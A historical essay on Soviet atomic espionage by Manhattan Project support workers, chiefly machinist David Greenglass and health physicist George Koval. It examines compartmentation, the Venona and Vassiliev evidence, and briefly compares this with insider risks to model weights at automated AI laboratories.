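# Machinists, technicians and facilities staff as espionage targets, from the Manhattan Project to automated AI laboratories

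## What a support worker can give away, and how the wartime bomb project was organized

The best-known cases of atomic espionage date from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War with British and Canadian help. Most accounts center on physicists, above all Klaus Fuchs, who sent the Soviet Union both theory and weapon designs. Some support workers also spied for Moscow. These are people whose jobs give them access to a secret project's buildings, machines or documents but who do not direct its research. David Greenglass was a machinist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and George Koval was a radiation-safety officer at plants that made bomb materials. Clerks, guards and maintenance crews are also support workers. Security specialists call a worker who uses authorized access against the organization an insider.

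Can someone who does not do the research give away what matters? A congressional staff study, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), answered that the average employee could not have helped the Soviet Union much, however disloyal, because he lacked the education to understand and convey the main secrets. That is an argument about understanding. It has less force against a worker who hands over a document he cannot follow, and none against one who unlocks a door. So it helps to separate what a support worker can offer:

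- What the worker knows. Greenglass worked on molds for the bomb's explosive charges, and he could sketch and describe them.
- What the worker can copy or carry out. Army security officers found highly classified material in the baggage of a man whom the project's Chicago laboratory had dismissed.
- What the worker can let in or alter. At Oak Ridge, someone drove nails through the rubber covering of the electric cables that fed a uranium plant.

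The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, describes both the baggage case and the nails case. The baggage case shows more about the method than about the job, since a clerk could have packed the same bag. Investigators never found who drove the nails, though the evidence pointed strongly to disgruntled employees.

The question of what a support worker can give away arises again with artificial intelligence. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of the file and suitable computers can run the model. An automated laboratory is an AI developer whose AI systems do most of the research, while people still do physical, security and supervisory work. Smuggling something out could matter more there than it did in 1945, because a copied weights file is already the finished product.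 A drawing of a bomb is quite a few steps away from a bomb, as the historian Wellerstein (2012) points out in *Soviet drawings of an American bomb*.

### The sites and the soldiers

The Army took over the atomic program in 1942, and General Leslie Groves ran it. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from the far more common uranium-238. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium in reactors. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs.

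The operation in Dayton, Ohio, was much smaller. The Monsanto Chemical Company rented properties there and turned them into laboratories for making and purifying polonium, a radioactive metal that Los Alamos needed for one tiny component. The project's official history, which the US Department of Energy quotes, called this work "perhaps essential to the success of that bomb."

All these places were short of skilled workers. According to the Department of Energy's *The Army and the Origins of the Nuclear Security Enterprise*, a shortage of some 2,500 electricians seriously endangered construction schedules at Hanford and Oak Ridge. The Army had plenty of soldiers with useful trades, and on May 22, 1943 it formed the Special Engineer Detachment (SED) to bring them together. *Special Engineer Detachment*, a short history from Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant, gives the unit's initial strength as 334 men.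 By September 1945 the unit had more than 1,800 at Los Alamos and more than 1,200 at Oak Ridge. At the height of the war effort, 42 percent of the Los Alamos workforce wore an Army uniform.

These men do not fit the congressional picture of the average employee very well. Their mean score on the Army's general classification test was 133, the highest of any unit in the Army. *Engineers behind the Manhattan Project* (Spivey, 2025) reports that about 29 percent held college degrees. Many worked directly with scientists, and others were mechanics, machinists or electronics technicians. A separate unit of nearly 500 soldiers, the Provisional Engineer Detachment, ran the power and steam plants at Los Alamos, staffed the mess halls, and looked after the vehicles, buildings and roads. That unit is the closest wartime counterpart to a company's facilities staff today.

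### How the implosion bomb works

Los Alamos built two types of bomb. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another down a gun barrel. The other type used plutonium and worked by implosion, in which surrounding explosives squeeze a core that is otherwise not dense enough to explode. The laboratory tested this type in New Mexico in July 1945, and the Air Forces dropped one on Nagasaki. The espionage cases center on the implosion design.

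1. An electrical firing unit triggers 32 detonators, spread over the surface of a sphere, at the same instant.
2. Each detonator sets off an explosive lens beneath it. Left to itself, a blast that starts at one point bulges outward as it travels. The lens combines a fast explosive with a slower one, and the slower one holds back the middle of the blast wave until the edges have caught up and passed it. The wave leaves the lens curving inward.
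3. The 32 waves merge into a single closing sphere. It drives through a further layer of explosive and through shells of metal, and it compresses the plutonium core at the center. In the denser core, neutrons from one splitting atom are far more likely to hit and split another.
4. The same pressure crushes the initiator, a small source of polonium and beryllium inside the core. The two metals mix and release a burst of neutrons, which starts the chain reaction while the core is at its tightest.

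The principle is simple, but the Department of Energy's *Implosion Design* attributes the difficulty to the precision the explosives required. If one side of the sphere closes before the other, the core deforms instead of shrinking. Los Alamos spent much of 1944 refining the shape of the lenses and had solved the symmetry problem by April 1945.

Much of that precision depended on workshop labor. Machinists made the molds that shaped the lenses. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Electronics and Detonators* (2017) notes that technicians generally did electronics work by hand at the time, and they built the bomb's circuits that way too. The initiator depended on the polonium from Dayton. A worker could therefore spend the war close to one of the hardest parts of the bomb without being able to calculate anything about it.

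### Compartmentation

The Army's main defense against talkative or disloyal employees was compartmentation. Under this system, project regulations allowed workers to have information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as they needed. Employees worked in small teams, and no team could inspect or discuss another's work.

Groves's officers also applied the principle outside the laboratories. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, they split up plant blueprints so that no single reader could see the whole, and barred suppliers from making and assembling an item in the same place. Plant managers had to divide their orders for raw materials among several firms so that nobody could guess the purpose from the quantities.

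This seems to have worked on most of the workforce. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that about 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian efforts, of whom only a few hundred could have given away wide-ranging, vital information. A large share did not know that their work was related to atomic bombs. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a general history of the program, some found out from radio reports of the Hiroshima bombing.

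J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, held that scientists could not solve the bomb's problems without talking to one another, and the laboratory started a weekly colloquium. Groves complained, and the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* records that the two men compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Machinists at Los Alamos were therefore not supposed to learn about the bomb as a whole.

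In practice he could see and hear more than that. SED men with white badges could enter the most restricted areas. The laboratory's only control on conversation was to urge people to think before they spoke, and its night patrols found on average some thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock away. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reproduces a passage from the official history that reports, for the whole project since September 1943, more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk or leaked information and corrective action in more than 1,200 breaches of the rules on classified material. Most of the leaks came from carelessness or ignorance, and the usual penalty was a reprimand and a warning. The counts include only what security officers noticed, and those officers learned of the Soviet espionage at Los Alamos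 only after the war.

Scientists disliked the system, and some thought it did real harm. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had been among the first to press for secrecy about uranium, told a committee of Congress after the war that the project could have had its uranium-235 eighteen months earlier if the people who held the two halves of the answer had been free to talk to each other. On another occasion he said that compartmentation was not very successful, because significant matters gradually leaked through. The eighteen months is one opponent's estimate, made in hindsight. But his two complaints are compatible, because a rule can slow down the people who obey it and still fail to keep a curious sergeant from picking up information.

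Even when everyone follows it, compartmentation mainly protects knowledge. Splitting up a blueprint makes each stolen sheet less useful, but compartmentation does not stop someone who can reach a power cable from damaging it. To counter sabotage, the Army relied on guards, inspections and a counterintelligence corps that investigated every unexplained breakdown. Some of the corps' agents disguised themselves as electricians and painters, presumably because few people question why such workers are in a building.

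### The Soviet services and the surviving evidence

Two Soviet organizations ran separate sources in the American project. Greenglass worked for the NKGB, the state-security service and a forerunner of the KGB, and Koval worked for the GRU, military intelligence. Nearly all the good documents come from the NKGB's side, which greatly limits what anyone can now know about Koval.

The oldest evidence is what the spies admitted. Greenglass pleaded guilty and testified in 1951 against his sister Ethel Rosenberg and her husband Julius. He spoke under oath, and defense lawyers could question him. But he was awaiting sentence, and prosecutors had named his wife as a co-conspirator without charging her, so he had strong reasons to please them. Confessions without a trial can be even less reliable. The British physicist Allan Nunn May said that he had given the Soviets a report on atomic energy as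 he knew it, and that most of what he gave was about to appear in print. The congressional staff pointed out that he had known far more than anyone had published even by 1951, so one of the two statements had to be false.

Venona, the American program that decrypted part of the Soviet cable traffic of the 1940s, supplies evidence that nobody prepared for a court. Soviet officers enciphered their messages with one-time pads, sheets of random numbers that make a message unbreakable so long as nobody uses a sheet twice. The pads' manufacturer produced extra copies of some sheets, and American codebreakers found the overlaps. The Department of Defense's *Venona*, a formerly top-secret history of the program, gives the results for the messages that the NKGB's New York office sent to Moscow:

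| Year | Messages sent (1942, 1943: estimates) | Translations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 1,277 | 23 | 2% |
| 1943 | 1,356 | 205 | 15% |
| 1944 | 860 | 418 | 49% |
| 1945 | 1,199 | 51 | 4% |

The coverage is therefore good for 1944 and thin for 1945, when the bomb was finished. Many of the translations also have large gaps. A name in a cable does not prove that the person was a spy. Soviet officers gave cover names to Roosevelt and Churchill too, and they sometimes discussed recruiting someone but left no later message showing whether they had succeeded. Analysts identified 221 of the cover names in the New York NKGB traffic and failed to identify 322.

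Venona's coverage of the GRU is far worse. The GRU's New York office sent about 600 espionage messages in 1944 and 1945, and the codebreakers could read none of them. We therefore can't tell from a GRU source's absence from Venona whether he was active or what he delivered.

The Vassiliev notebooks fill some of the gaps. Alexander Vassiliev, a journalist and former KGB officer, worked in the KGB's archive from early 1994 to early 1996 for a book project that the Russian foreign intelligence service had approved. He could not photocopy anything, so he took notes by hand and copied many passages word for word. The notebooks run to 1,115 pages and draw on the first volume of the NKGB's file on the American bomb project, which stops at the end of 1945.

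Nobody outside Russia can compare these notes with the originals, but Haynes and Klehr (2009), in *Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks*, consider them genuine. Their best argument is that the notes contain, in plain text, the missing parts of cables that Venona had only partly broken, and give real names for cover names that American analysts had been unable to identify. The people named match the biographical details in the cables. Haynes and Klehr have a stake in the notes being genuine, since they wrote a book with Vassiliev from this material. Still, a forger would have had a hard time getting so many independent details to agree. The more serious limitation is that the notes come from KGB files, which are a poor source on the GRU's agents.

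Russian publications since 2007 vary widely in value. The state nuclear company Rosatom has been printing original papers of the Soviet bomb project, and one of its 2007 volumes contains a drawing of the American implosion bomb, with labels, from a report of January 28, 1946. The drawing includes the lenses and the initiator. Wellerstein, who found it, notes that the report's writers did not yet have a settled word for implosion and wrote of an "explosion inside" bomb. Such a document is strong evidence of what information Soviet physicists had and by what date, but weaker evidence of who supplied it. Wellerstein is unsure whether the report's writers knew the source.

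Official statements about individual spies deserve more suspicion. Koval's name became widely known only in November 2007, when President Vladimir Putin posthumously awarded him Russia's highest honor, and the claims about what he achieved came from the state that had employed him. Haynes and Klehr warn that government statements about espionage often have more to do with public relations than with the truth, and a medal ceremony is an obvious occasion for public relations. Greenglass is much better documented than Koval because his testimony, the NKGB's cables and its files can be checked against one another.

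## 1944–1946: David Greenglass, the Los Alamos machinist

David Greenglass was 22 when he reached Los Alamos in August 1944. He came from the Lower East Side of New York, had joined the Young Communist League at 16, and had worked as a machinist before he entered the Army in April 1943. The Army moved him into the SED in the summer of 1944 and sent him to Oak Ridge for two weeks. He heard lectures on secrecy there, but his superiors at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos did not tell him what the project was making.

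Most of this account comes from Greenglass's testimony in March 1951 at the trial of his sister, Ethel Rosenberg, and her husband, Julius. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed the testimony at length. Greenglass worked in the smallest of three machine shops in the laboratory's technical area. It served the high-explosives group, led by the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky. Some orders came through a procurement office, and others came from scientists who walked in with a rough sketch and explained what they wanted. Much of the work was on molds for casting explosive lenses.

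In 2020, Alan Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, called Greenglass "semi-skilled." But Greenglass's superiors made him assistant foreman, and he ran the shop for about two months before he left the Army in February 1946.

### Recruitment through the family

For about three months, compartmentation kept Greenglass from knowing that he was working on an atomic bomb. Then his wife Ruth came to Albuquerque for their wedding anniversary at the end of November 1944. On a walk outside the city, she told him that, according to Julius Rosenberg, he was working on the bomb, and that Rosenberg wanted information about it for the Soviet Union. Greenglass testified that he refused, thought about it overnight and agreed in the morning. He described the laboratory's layout to her, estimated how many people worked in the technical area, and named some of the scientists, including the Danish physicist Niels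 Bohr, who went by "Mr. Baker" at Los Alamos. Ruth wrote nothing down because Rosenberg had told her to memorize the information.

The NKGB's papers match this account quite well. *Translation of original notes from KGB archival files* (Vassiliev, 2007) contains Vassiliev's copy of a cable of December 15, 1944, in which the New York office told Moscow that Ruth was back and that her husband was willing to report on the laboratory. The cable included the names of Kistiakowsky and Oppenheimer, both of which Greenglass remembered giving, and his claim to know colleagues who thought the Soviet Union, as the main ally, should be told about the work. According to a report of January 8, 1945, Rosenberg had recruited Ruth first and coached her before the trip.

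No Soviet officer had to go near New Mexico for this. A soldier's wife visiting him on their anniversary gave the laboratory's security officers no reason to be suspicious.

### What Moscow wanted to know

Moscow replied on December 21. It did not want one of its officers to meet Greenglass. Rosenberg should handle him, since nobody would find meetings between relatives suspicious. The reply included a list of questions, which Vassiliev copied twice, from two different files. In paraphrase, Moscow asked for:

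- the location of "Camp-2," the NKGB's name for the laboratory, with its workshops and their functions, communications, power sources, supply, buildings and internal rules;
- the names, positions, duties and living conditions of the staff he knew, with a separate list of those who belonged to the sympathetic group he had described;
- information on the work going on in Los Alamos, "40 miles from Camp-2."

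The last question shows how little Moscow knew, because Camp-2 was Los Alamos. The same reply described Oppenheimer only as a major authority who oversaw the work there.

A machinist could answer most of this without understanding any physics. He knew what each workshop did because jobs went to whichever shop was less busy. He knew where orders came from and who signed for them. As an enlisted man, he also heard other soldiers complain, so he could guess who might be open to an approach. A theoretical physicist might have known less about the supply system.

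Soviet intelligence also had few other people to ask. Klaus Fuchs had moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, and his courier did not meet him again until February 1945. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist who had volunteered a report in October, had returned to Los Alamos.

The questions about power and buildings were more likely meant to help the NKGB get more agents in than to prepare for sabotage, which nothing in Vassiliev's notes suggests. By February 1944 the NKGB had drawn up plans to place people in the towns around Santa Fe, and for that it would have needed to know the laboratory's rules and routines and the politics of its staff.

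Greenglass seems to have answered the questions. The first item in the NKGB's list of his material is a four-page report on the laboratory with a general plan and five sketches of individual buildings. The report is undated, but it fits the questions closely. He also passed on gossip about the schedule, reporting that a visiting colonel had warned groups at the laboratory that at their present pace the Germans or the Russians might use such a bomb first.

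### The January meetings in New York

Greenglass arrived in New York on leave on January 1, 1945. A few days later Rosenberg came to his apartment in the morning and asked him to write down whatever he knew about the bomb. Greenglass wrote that evening, and Rosenberg collected the papers the next day. They included sketches of lens molds, a list of scientists, and a list of people who seemed sympathetic to communism and might help.

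Rosenberg also described the gun-type bomb, the design later used at Hiroshima, so that Greenglass would know what to look for. Rosenberg may have learned of it through Hall, who had described the weapon to his Soviet contact in October as a kind of cannon inside a bomb. The Army had spent months keeping Greenglass from learning what his work was for. But compartmentation cannot keep a spy ignorant when his handlers know more about the project than he does, and Greenglass's recruiters explained the work to him in a conversation.

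A day or two later the couples had dinner at the Rosenbergs' apartment and arranged how a courier would identify himself in New Mexico. Rosenberg cut the side of a Jell-O box in two. Ruth put one piece in her wallet and Rosenberg kept the other.

Greenglass also testified that a few nights later Rosenberg introduced him to a Russian on First Avenue. The two men drove around for about twenty minutes in a car belonging to Greenglass's father-in-law. The Russian asked for the formula of the lens's curve, the type of explosive, and the means of detonation. Greenglass said he was busy driving and did not have the answers anyway.

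The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy later cited this drive as proof that Greenglass lacked the training to supply a lens formula, which made it the best-known evidence of his limits. The story rests on his word. Vassiliev's notes mention no such meeting, and Moscow had called one undesirable only weeks before. The New York office may have gone ahead anyway, or Vassiliev may have left the report out of his notes. But Greenglass was awaiting sentence when he gave his account, so he had good reason to stress how little he had been able to tell.

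### Harry Gold's visit

Ruth moved to Albuquerque in the spring, and Greenglass spent his weekends with her there. One Sunday in June 1945 a stranger knocked, said that Julius had sent him, and produced the other piece of the Jell-O box. He was Harry Gold, a courier who also worked with Fuchs. Greenglass had nothing ready, so Gold left and came back in the afternoon. In the meantime Greenglass filled sheets of paper with sketches, explanations and more names of possible recruits. He had started to tell Gold about one of these men that morning, but Gold had cut him short.

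In court, Greenglass first dated Gold's visit to the first Sunday in June and a little later to the third. NKGB cables from New York to Moscow reported that Gold had delivered the material from Fuchs and Greenglass on June 11. The third Sunday was June 17, so the first date was right. The slip is small and does not suggest that Greenglass made up the visit.

### The sketches and Walter Koski's testimony

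Greenglass redrew his sketches from memory for the trial, one in June 1950 and the others while the trial was under way. Nobody in the courtroom had the originals, so the exhibits show what he could remember about six years later.

The January sketch showed a lens mold with a hollow center and four curved sides, rather like a four-leaf clover. Workers poured explosive into the mold, let it take shape, and removed the mold. Letters on the sketch marked the curve, frame and width, and a separate sheet explained them. The first June sketch showed the same kind of mold from the front, loaded with explosive and fitted with detonators, around a steel tube. The second showed the whole experiment from the side. A light shone through the tube, and a camera photographed the tube collapsing as the lenses exploded around it. The tube presumably stood in for the bomb's core, since a flat ring of lenses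 is easier to build and photograph than a sphere.

Walter Koski, the physical chemist who had run these experiments, testified that the exhibits were reasonably accurate. He recognized the two mold sketches as replicas of drawings he had submitted to the shop between mid-1944 and mid-1945. He said that no textbook or journal covered the subject, and that an expert could have learned from the sketches and Greenglass's descriptions how the lenses worked in principle and worked out what Los Alamos was doing.

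The Rosenbergs' lawyer then got Koski to concede that the sketches gave no dimensions. Koski said that the overall size did not matter but the relative dimensions did, and he agreed that the sketches did not show those either. The abridged transcript on the website Famous Trials ends soon afterwards. In the fuller version that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed, the prosecutor returned to the point, and Koski agreed that the mold sketches did show relative dimensions, in the sense of how the parts related to one another. The two answers are just about consistent if the second refers to the general arrangement. A Soviet designer would have learned what kind of device to build but would still have had to work out the curve.

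Koski also explained that a rough sketch of the curve was not precise enough, so while a mold was in progress his group sent someone to the shop to draw the exact shape on the metal that the machinists were cutting. Greenglass therefore did not need a formula to answer the Russian's question. He could have traced or measured the curve in his own shop, but nothing in his testimony suggests that he ever did. By his own account he wrote up each package himself, within a few hours, while he was away from the laboratory. A more diligent spy in the same job could have done considerably more harm.

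### How he learned more than his job required

Los Alamos used colored badges to control access to information. Staff with white badges could attend the seminars and learn everything available about the bomb, while those with red badges could learn only what their jobs required. Steamfitters and ditch-diggers wore blue badges, which let them into the technical area but not near the equipment or experiments. Under this scheme, a machinist should have known about little besides molds.

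Greenglass testified that his work took him to other parts of the project and that he had friends there. When a conversation turned to something he did not know, he listened closely and asked questions in a way the speakers would not notice. He learned who "Mr. Baker" was from a colleague's passing remark. The scientists seem to have told him little directly. Koski said that he rarely spoke to the machinists and usually dealt with the two sergeants in charge of the shop. So Greenglass probably got much of what he knew from other soldiers who had picked it up in the same way.

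Knowledge of this kind contains mistakes. In June 1945, about a month before the first atomic test at Alamogordo, in the New Mexico desert, Greenglass wrote for Gold that an explosion would take place there. But he thought it would be an ordinary explosion, with enough high explosive to match the force expected of the atomic bomb. New York cabled Moscow on June 13 that, according to Hall, Fuchs and Greenglass, the bomb would be tested in July, so Greenglass had helped confirm the date even though he had misunderstood the event.

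### The cross section of September 1945

Greenglass knew more by September, when he came to New York on leave again, and he told Rosenberg that he now had a pretty good description of the atom bomb. Ruth did not want to hand it over, but he told her that he had gone this far and would do the rest. In a few hours he filled about twelve pages, including a cross section of the implosion bomb with lettered parts, and the couple drove them to the Rosenbergs' apartment. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History dates this delivery to the middle of 1945, but the NKGB's record dates it to September 20, which agrees with Greenglass's testimony.

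When Greenglass came to explain the cross section in court, the Rosenbergs' own lawyer asked the judge to seal it. The judge cleared the room of spectators but let reporters stay, and the *New York Times* published an outline of his testimony. Greenglass described lenses with two detonators each, 72 condensers to fire them, a plastic sphere that shielded the explosive from the plutonium, and a beryllium source of neutrons at the center. The scheme was right, but some of the details were wrong. If each detonator had its own condenser, 72 condensers would mean 36 lenses, but the bomb had 32. He also said that the bomb came down by parachute, but it fell free.

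### Money, and how far to believe him

Greenglass received $850 for his wartime deliveries, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy: $150 for the first delivery, $500 from Gold in June, and $200 from Rosenberg in September. Gold asked whether $500 would be enough and offered to try to get more after hearing that Ruth had had a miscarriage. Shortly before his arrest in June 1950, Greenglass received another $5,000 and was told to flee to Russia through Mexico.

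The committee's staff thought that money may have been a distinct factor for Greenglass, unlike for the scientists. Fuchs turned down $1,000 in February 1945, although he took smaller sums at other times. But by his own account, Greenglass agreed to spy the morning after his wife asked him, and he described no offer of payment in that conversation. He had been a communist for years and the people asking were his family, so money seems more likely to have kept him spying than to have made him start.

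Much of the case rests on Greenglass's testimony, which is weakest on his sister, Ethel Rosenberg. He told the jury that she had typed up his September notes. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that he later admitted deliberately implicating her to protect his wife, Ruth, and for the sake of his children. He no longer remembered who had done the typing and thought it might have been Ruth. His earlier testimony, released in 2015, did not specifically mention Ethel's involvement in delivering the secrets.

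Protecting Ruth gave Greenglass no reason to misdescribe a lens mold. Koski could check his technical testimony, and the NKGB's papers mostly support his account of the dates and routes of the deliveries. He also had reasons to play down his own part. He testified that after the war Rosenberg had pressed him to study nuclear physics at Soviet expense, and that he had never bothered. An NKGB report of June 1946 describes him as eager to use his right to a year of free education and waiting for advice on which college to choose. The report doesn't prove much, because it reached Moscow through people who wanted him to look keen, but it suggests that he was less passive than he told the jury.

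### What his information was worth

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy judged Greenglass the least effective of the four atomic spies it examined. Its staff wrote that his bomb sketch had a theatrical quality and must have counted for little beside the quantitative data from Fuchs. They cited the missing formula and an exchange between Gold and his Soviet superior. When the superior sent Gold west again to see Fuchs, Gold suggested visiting Greenglass too, and the superior replied that it was not worth while. The staff took this as a sign that Moscow had lost interest in Greenglass.

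The NKGB's cables allow a simpler explanation. Gold next met Fuchs on September 19, 1945, and the New York office had already arranged to see Greenglass in New York that week. Rosenberg passed on Greenglass's material on the 20th. If this was the trip Gold had in mind, there was no point in sending him to Albuquerque, because Greenglass was on leave in Manhattan.

The Soviet side also had a higher opinion of Greenglass than the committee did. In October 1945, after the FBI had detained another source, Moscow ordered a temporary break with its most valuable agents. Vassiliev lists five of them, and Greenglass is there with Fuchs, Hall, Rosenberg and Gold. The NKGB's list of his material has four entries:

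1. the report on the laboratory, 4 pages and 5 sketches;
2. material on preparing a uranium bomb, with calculations, information on its construction, and information on an electromagnetic method of obtaining uranium-235, 33 pages, graded "highly valuable";
3. an item on the problem of obtaining uranium-235, of unstated length;
4. a description of the atomic bomb, 22 pages.

The list is hard to reconcile with his testimony. He remembered about twelve pages in September, but the list has 22 for the bomb alone. Retyping or translation might explain the difference. The 33-page item is more puzzling, since a machinist who could not supply a formula seems an unlikely source of calculations. The electromagnetic method was used at Oak Ridge, where he had spent two weeks. Perhaps he passed on documents that he never admitted taking, or perhaps an NKGB clerk filed someone else's papers under his name.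 The notes do not show which explanation, if either, is right. The committee's staff did not know about the list and ranked him largely on his own account of what he had given.

A high rating from the NKGB also doesn't prove that the material was used. According to a plan drawn up in autumn 1945, the Soviet bomb laboratory held up to 3,000 pages of NKGB material and had barely used it. The items in Greenglass's file whose lengths are known total 59 pages. In March 1945, the New York office had complained that its five sources on the bomb, including Greenglass and Fuchs, could not provide everything the country needed. An internal report that August overstated Greenglass's position, describing him as a mechanical engineer when he was a machinist.

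Timing probably affected the value of Greenglass's material more than length did. His January sketches reached New York about six weeks before Gold found Fuchs again, when Moscow had very little from inside Los Alamos. The September cross section, which made a strong impression in court, arrived three months after Fuchs had handed over what appears to have been the design of the test device. By then Greenglass could mostly confirm what Moscow already had. Soviet intelligence officers in New York had reported in July that the accounts of the first bomb from Greenglass, Fuchs and Hall mostly overlapped.

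Greenglass's information was still useful where it overlapped with Fuchs's. An intelligence service that relies on one physicist has to worry that he is mistaken or that someone is deceiving it, and a machinist from a different part of the laboratory is a good check. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy acknowledged this. Its staff also thought Greenglass might have passed on practical knowledge of lens molds, his own narrow field, that went beyond Fuchs's understanding. They wrote that he would have been far more important if there had been no Fuchs.

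Rosenberg urged Greenglass in September 1945 to stay on at Los Alamos as a civilian, but Greenglass wanted to go home. In March 1948, two years after he had left the Army, Moscow was still asking whether he could get a job at Los Alamos again.

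## 1944–1948: George Koval, the radiation-safety officer

George Koval, who spied on the bomb project for Soviet military intelligence (the GRU), was better educated than Greenglass, and his job took him into far more buildings. He had a chemistry degree from Moscow, and the GRU had trained him before he entered the US Army. Historians know a good deal about where he worked but much less about what he sent to Moscow.

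### From Sioux City to Oak Ridge

Koval was born in Sioux City, Iowa, in 1913, the son of Jewish immigrants from what is now Belarus. According to Smithsonian magazine's *George Koval*, he finished high school at 15, and neighbors remembered him speaking openly of his communist beliefs. He then studied electrical engineering at the University of Iowa for two and a half years. His father, a carpenter, was secretary of the local branch of an association that promoted Jewish settlement in the Soviet Union. In 1932 the family moved to Birobidzhan, in the Soviet Far East. Two years later George entered the Mendeleev Institute of Chemical Technology in Moscow. By the time he graduated with honors in 1939, he had a Soviet wife and Soviet citizenship.

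The GRU recruited him at about that time. The Red Army drafted him to explain his disappearance from Moscow, though Koval later wrote that he never took its oath or wore its uniform. In autumn 1940 he reached San Francisco on a small tanker and, by his own account, walked out through the control point with the captain and the captain's family.

In New York he worked for Raven Electric, which supplied General Electric and other firms and served as cover for the GRU's station in the city. His assignment was to collect American research on chemical and biological weapons. Raven got him a one-year draft deferment in February 1942, and the US Army inducted him in February 1943. The Army later sent him to City College in New York to study electrical engineering in a program for talented soldiers. His classmates, who were about ten years younger, looked up to him and noticed that he never seemed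 to do homework.

Early in 1944 the Army closed the program and sent most of its students to the infantry. Koval and about a dozen others from City College went to the SED instead, and in August he arrived at Oak Ridge.

### A job that crossed compartments

At Oak Ridge Koval's job title was health physics officer, though he was an enlisted man and still a sergeant when he moved to Dayton. Health physics was a new occupation that grew out of the bomb project. *Sleeper Agent*, Ann Hagedorn's biography of Koval, lists the occupation's tasks as measuring how much radiation workers could tolerate, limiting their exposure, inventing monitoring instruments, and running chemical tests (quoted in a review in the CIA's journal; CIA, 2021).

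James Schoke, an SED man from Chicago who developed radiation detectors, trained Koval to look after them. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James A. Schoke's Interview* (2014), he said that a health physicist searched for sources of radiation that could injure people, such as a contaminated chair or a sealed box in which workers handled radioactive material through rubber gloves. The health physicist then dealt with the source himself or called in maintenance.

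A health physicist has to go wherever there is radioactive material and needs some idea of what it is and how much is there, whereas a chemist can work on a single step of a process without hearing about the rest. To protect its workers, the project therefore had to relax compartmentation for the health physicist. Schoke had seen the same thing in his own group, whose instruments were in use all over the project. The people who serviced them needed broad access.

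At Oak Ridge, Koval had top-secret clearance, according to the FBI's files. *A Spy's Path* (2007), William Broad's article in the *New York Times*, describes him driving from building to building in his own Jeep, a privilege few soldiers had. Arnold Kramish, a City College classmate who worked in another Oak Ridge laboratory, told Broad that Koval had access to everything. That is probably too strong, since Koval's known postings did not include Los Alamos. Schoke thought Koval could probably enter the experimental reactor at Oak Ridge and the chemical plants next to it, but did not know exactly how far that access went.

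### Polonium at Dayton

On June 27, 1945, the Army transferred Koval to Dayton, again as a health physicist. He took a room in a boarding house, and the city directory listed him as a chemist with Monsanto. According to the Dayton Daily News article *Russian spy lived in Dayton, stole secrets*, he took no direct part in the research but could enter every part of the main laboratory, a former seminary.

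Dayton supplied the polonium for the implosion bomb's initiator. Reactor crews exposed bismuth to neutrons, which turned a tiny fraction of it into polonium-210. Dayton's chemists then dissolved the bismuth and separated out the polonium, which had to be very pure. Polonium gives off alpha particles, which knock neutrons out of light elements such as beryllium. Light impurities in the polonium would therefore produce stray neutrons constantly, and one of those could start the chain reaction too early.

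Polonium-210 also decays quickly, with a half-life of about 138 days, so initiators weaken and need a steady supply of new polonium to replace them. A spy who knew Dayton's output could estimate how many fresh initiators the United States could make, and from that roughly the maximum number of plutonium bombs it could keep ready.

Polonium was also awkward to handle because, as Schoke explained, it drifted through the air and settled on whatever was nearby, including the detectors. To measure a sample, a worker placed it on a thin platinum disk between two plates, and the detector counted the alpha particles. The worker also took a count with the detector empty and subtracted it from the result. Polonium on the plates raised the empty count, so someone had to keep sanding it off, and keeping the detectors clean was part of Koval's job. Schoke had collected samples from every sandpaper manufacturer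 to find a paper that gave off almost no alpha particles.

Schoke doubted that Koval had learned anything useful from him. Koval sent broken detectors back to Chicago rather than repairing them, and he might have attracted attention if he had opened one to trace the circuits. But Moscow would probably have cared more about the readings than the circuits. The detectors measured how much polonium a sample contained, and because Koval kept them working, he had a good excuse to be nearby when workers took the measurements.

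### Return to Moscow and the award of 2007

The Army discharged Koval in February 1946. Monsanto offered him a civilian job at Dayton, which would have kept him close to the polonium work, but he turned it down. Security checks were getting stricter, and a new one would probably have exposed the lies he had told the Army. Igor Gouzenko, a GRU code clerk in Canada, had also defected the previous September, setting off the hunt for atomic spies.

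Koval finished his degree at City College and in October 1948 sailed for France on an American passport. *Rossiiskaia Gazeta*, a Russian newspaper, later reported that he fled because American counterintelligence had found Soviet literature celebrating the Kovals as happy immigrants. If so, counterintelligence found it late, because he had stayed in New York for more than two years after leaving the Army.

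Koval got a poor reception in Moscow. The Red Army discharged him in 1949 as a private and an untrained rifleman, and he could not find proper work until the GRU helped him get a post at the Mendeleev Institute, where he taught chemistry for decades. The FBI started looking for him in 1954, while investigating someone else. It interviewed his old colleagues and asked them to keep the matter quiet.

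In 1999 Koval, by then short of money, asked at the American embassy in Moscow whether he was entitled to veterans' benefits, but he was not. The GRU then raised his pension, gave him awards and wrote an official history of his case. The CIA reviewer thinks it did so because it feared bad publicity. In 2002 the Russian historian Vladimir Lota published a book about a GRU spy code-named Delmar. On November 2, 2007, nearly two years after Koval's death, Putin named him a Hero of the Russian Federation and identified him as Delmar.

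### What he sent

The FBI's file on Koval fills six volumes and more than a thousand pages. It is good evidence about his life and his clearance, since agents interviewed many people who had known him. But the agents reached no conclusion about what he had done as a spy, so historians depend on Russian sources for that: the Kremlin's press release, Lota's book, the Defense Ministry's newspaper, and the GRU documents and histories that Hagedorn used. These sources agree quite well, but they are hardly independent, because all of them probably rely on the GRU's records.

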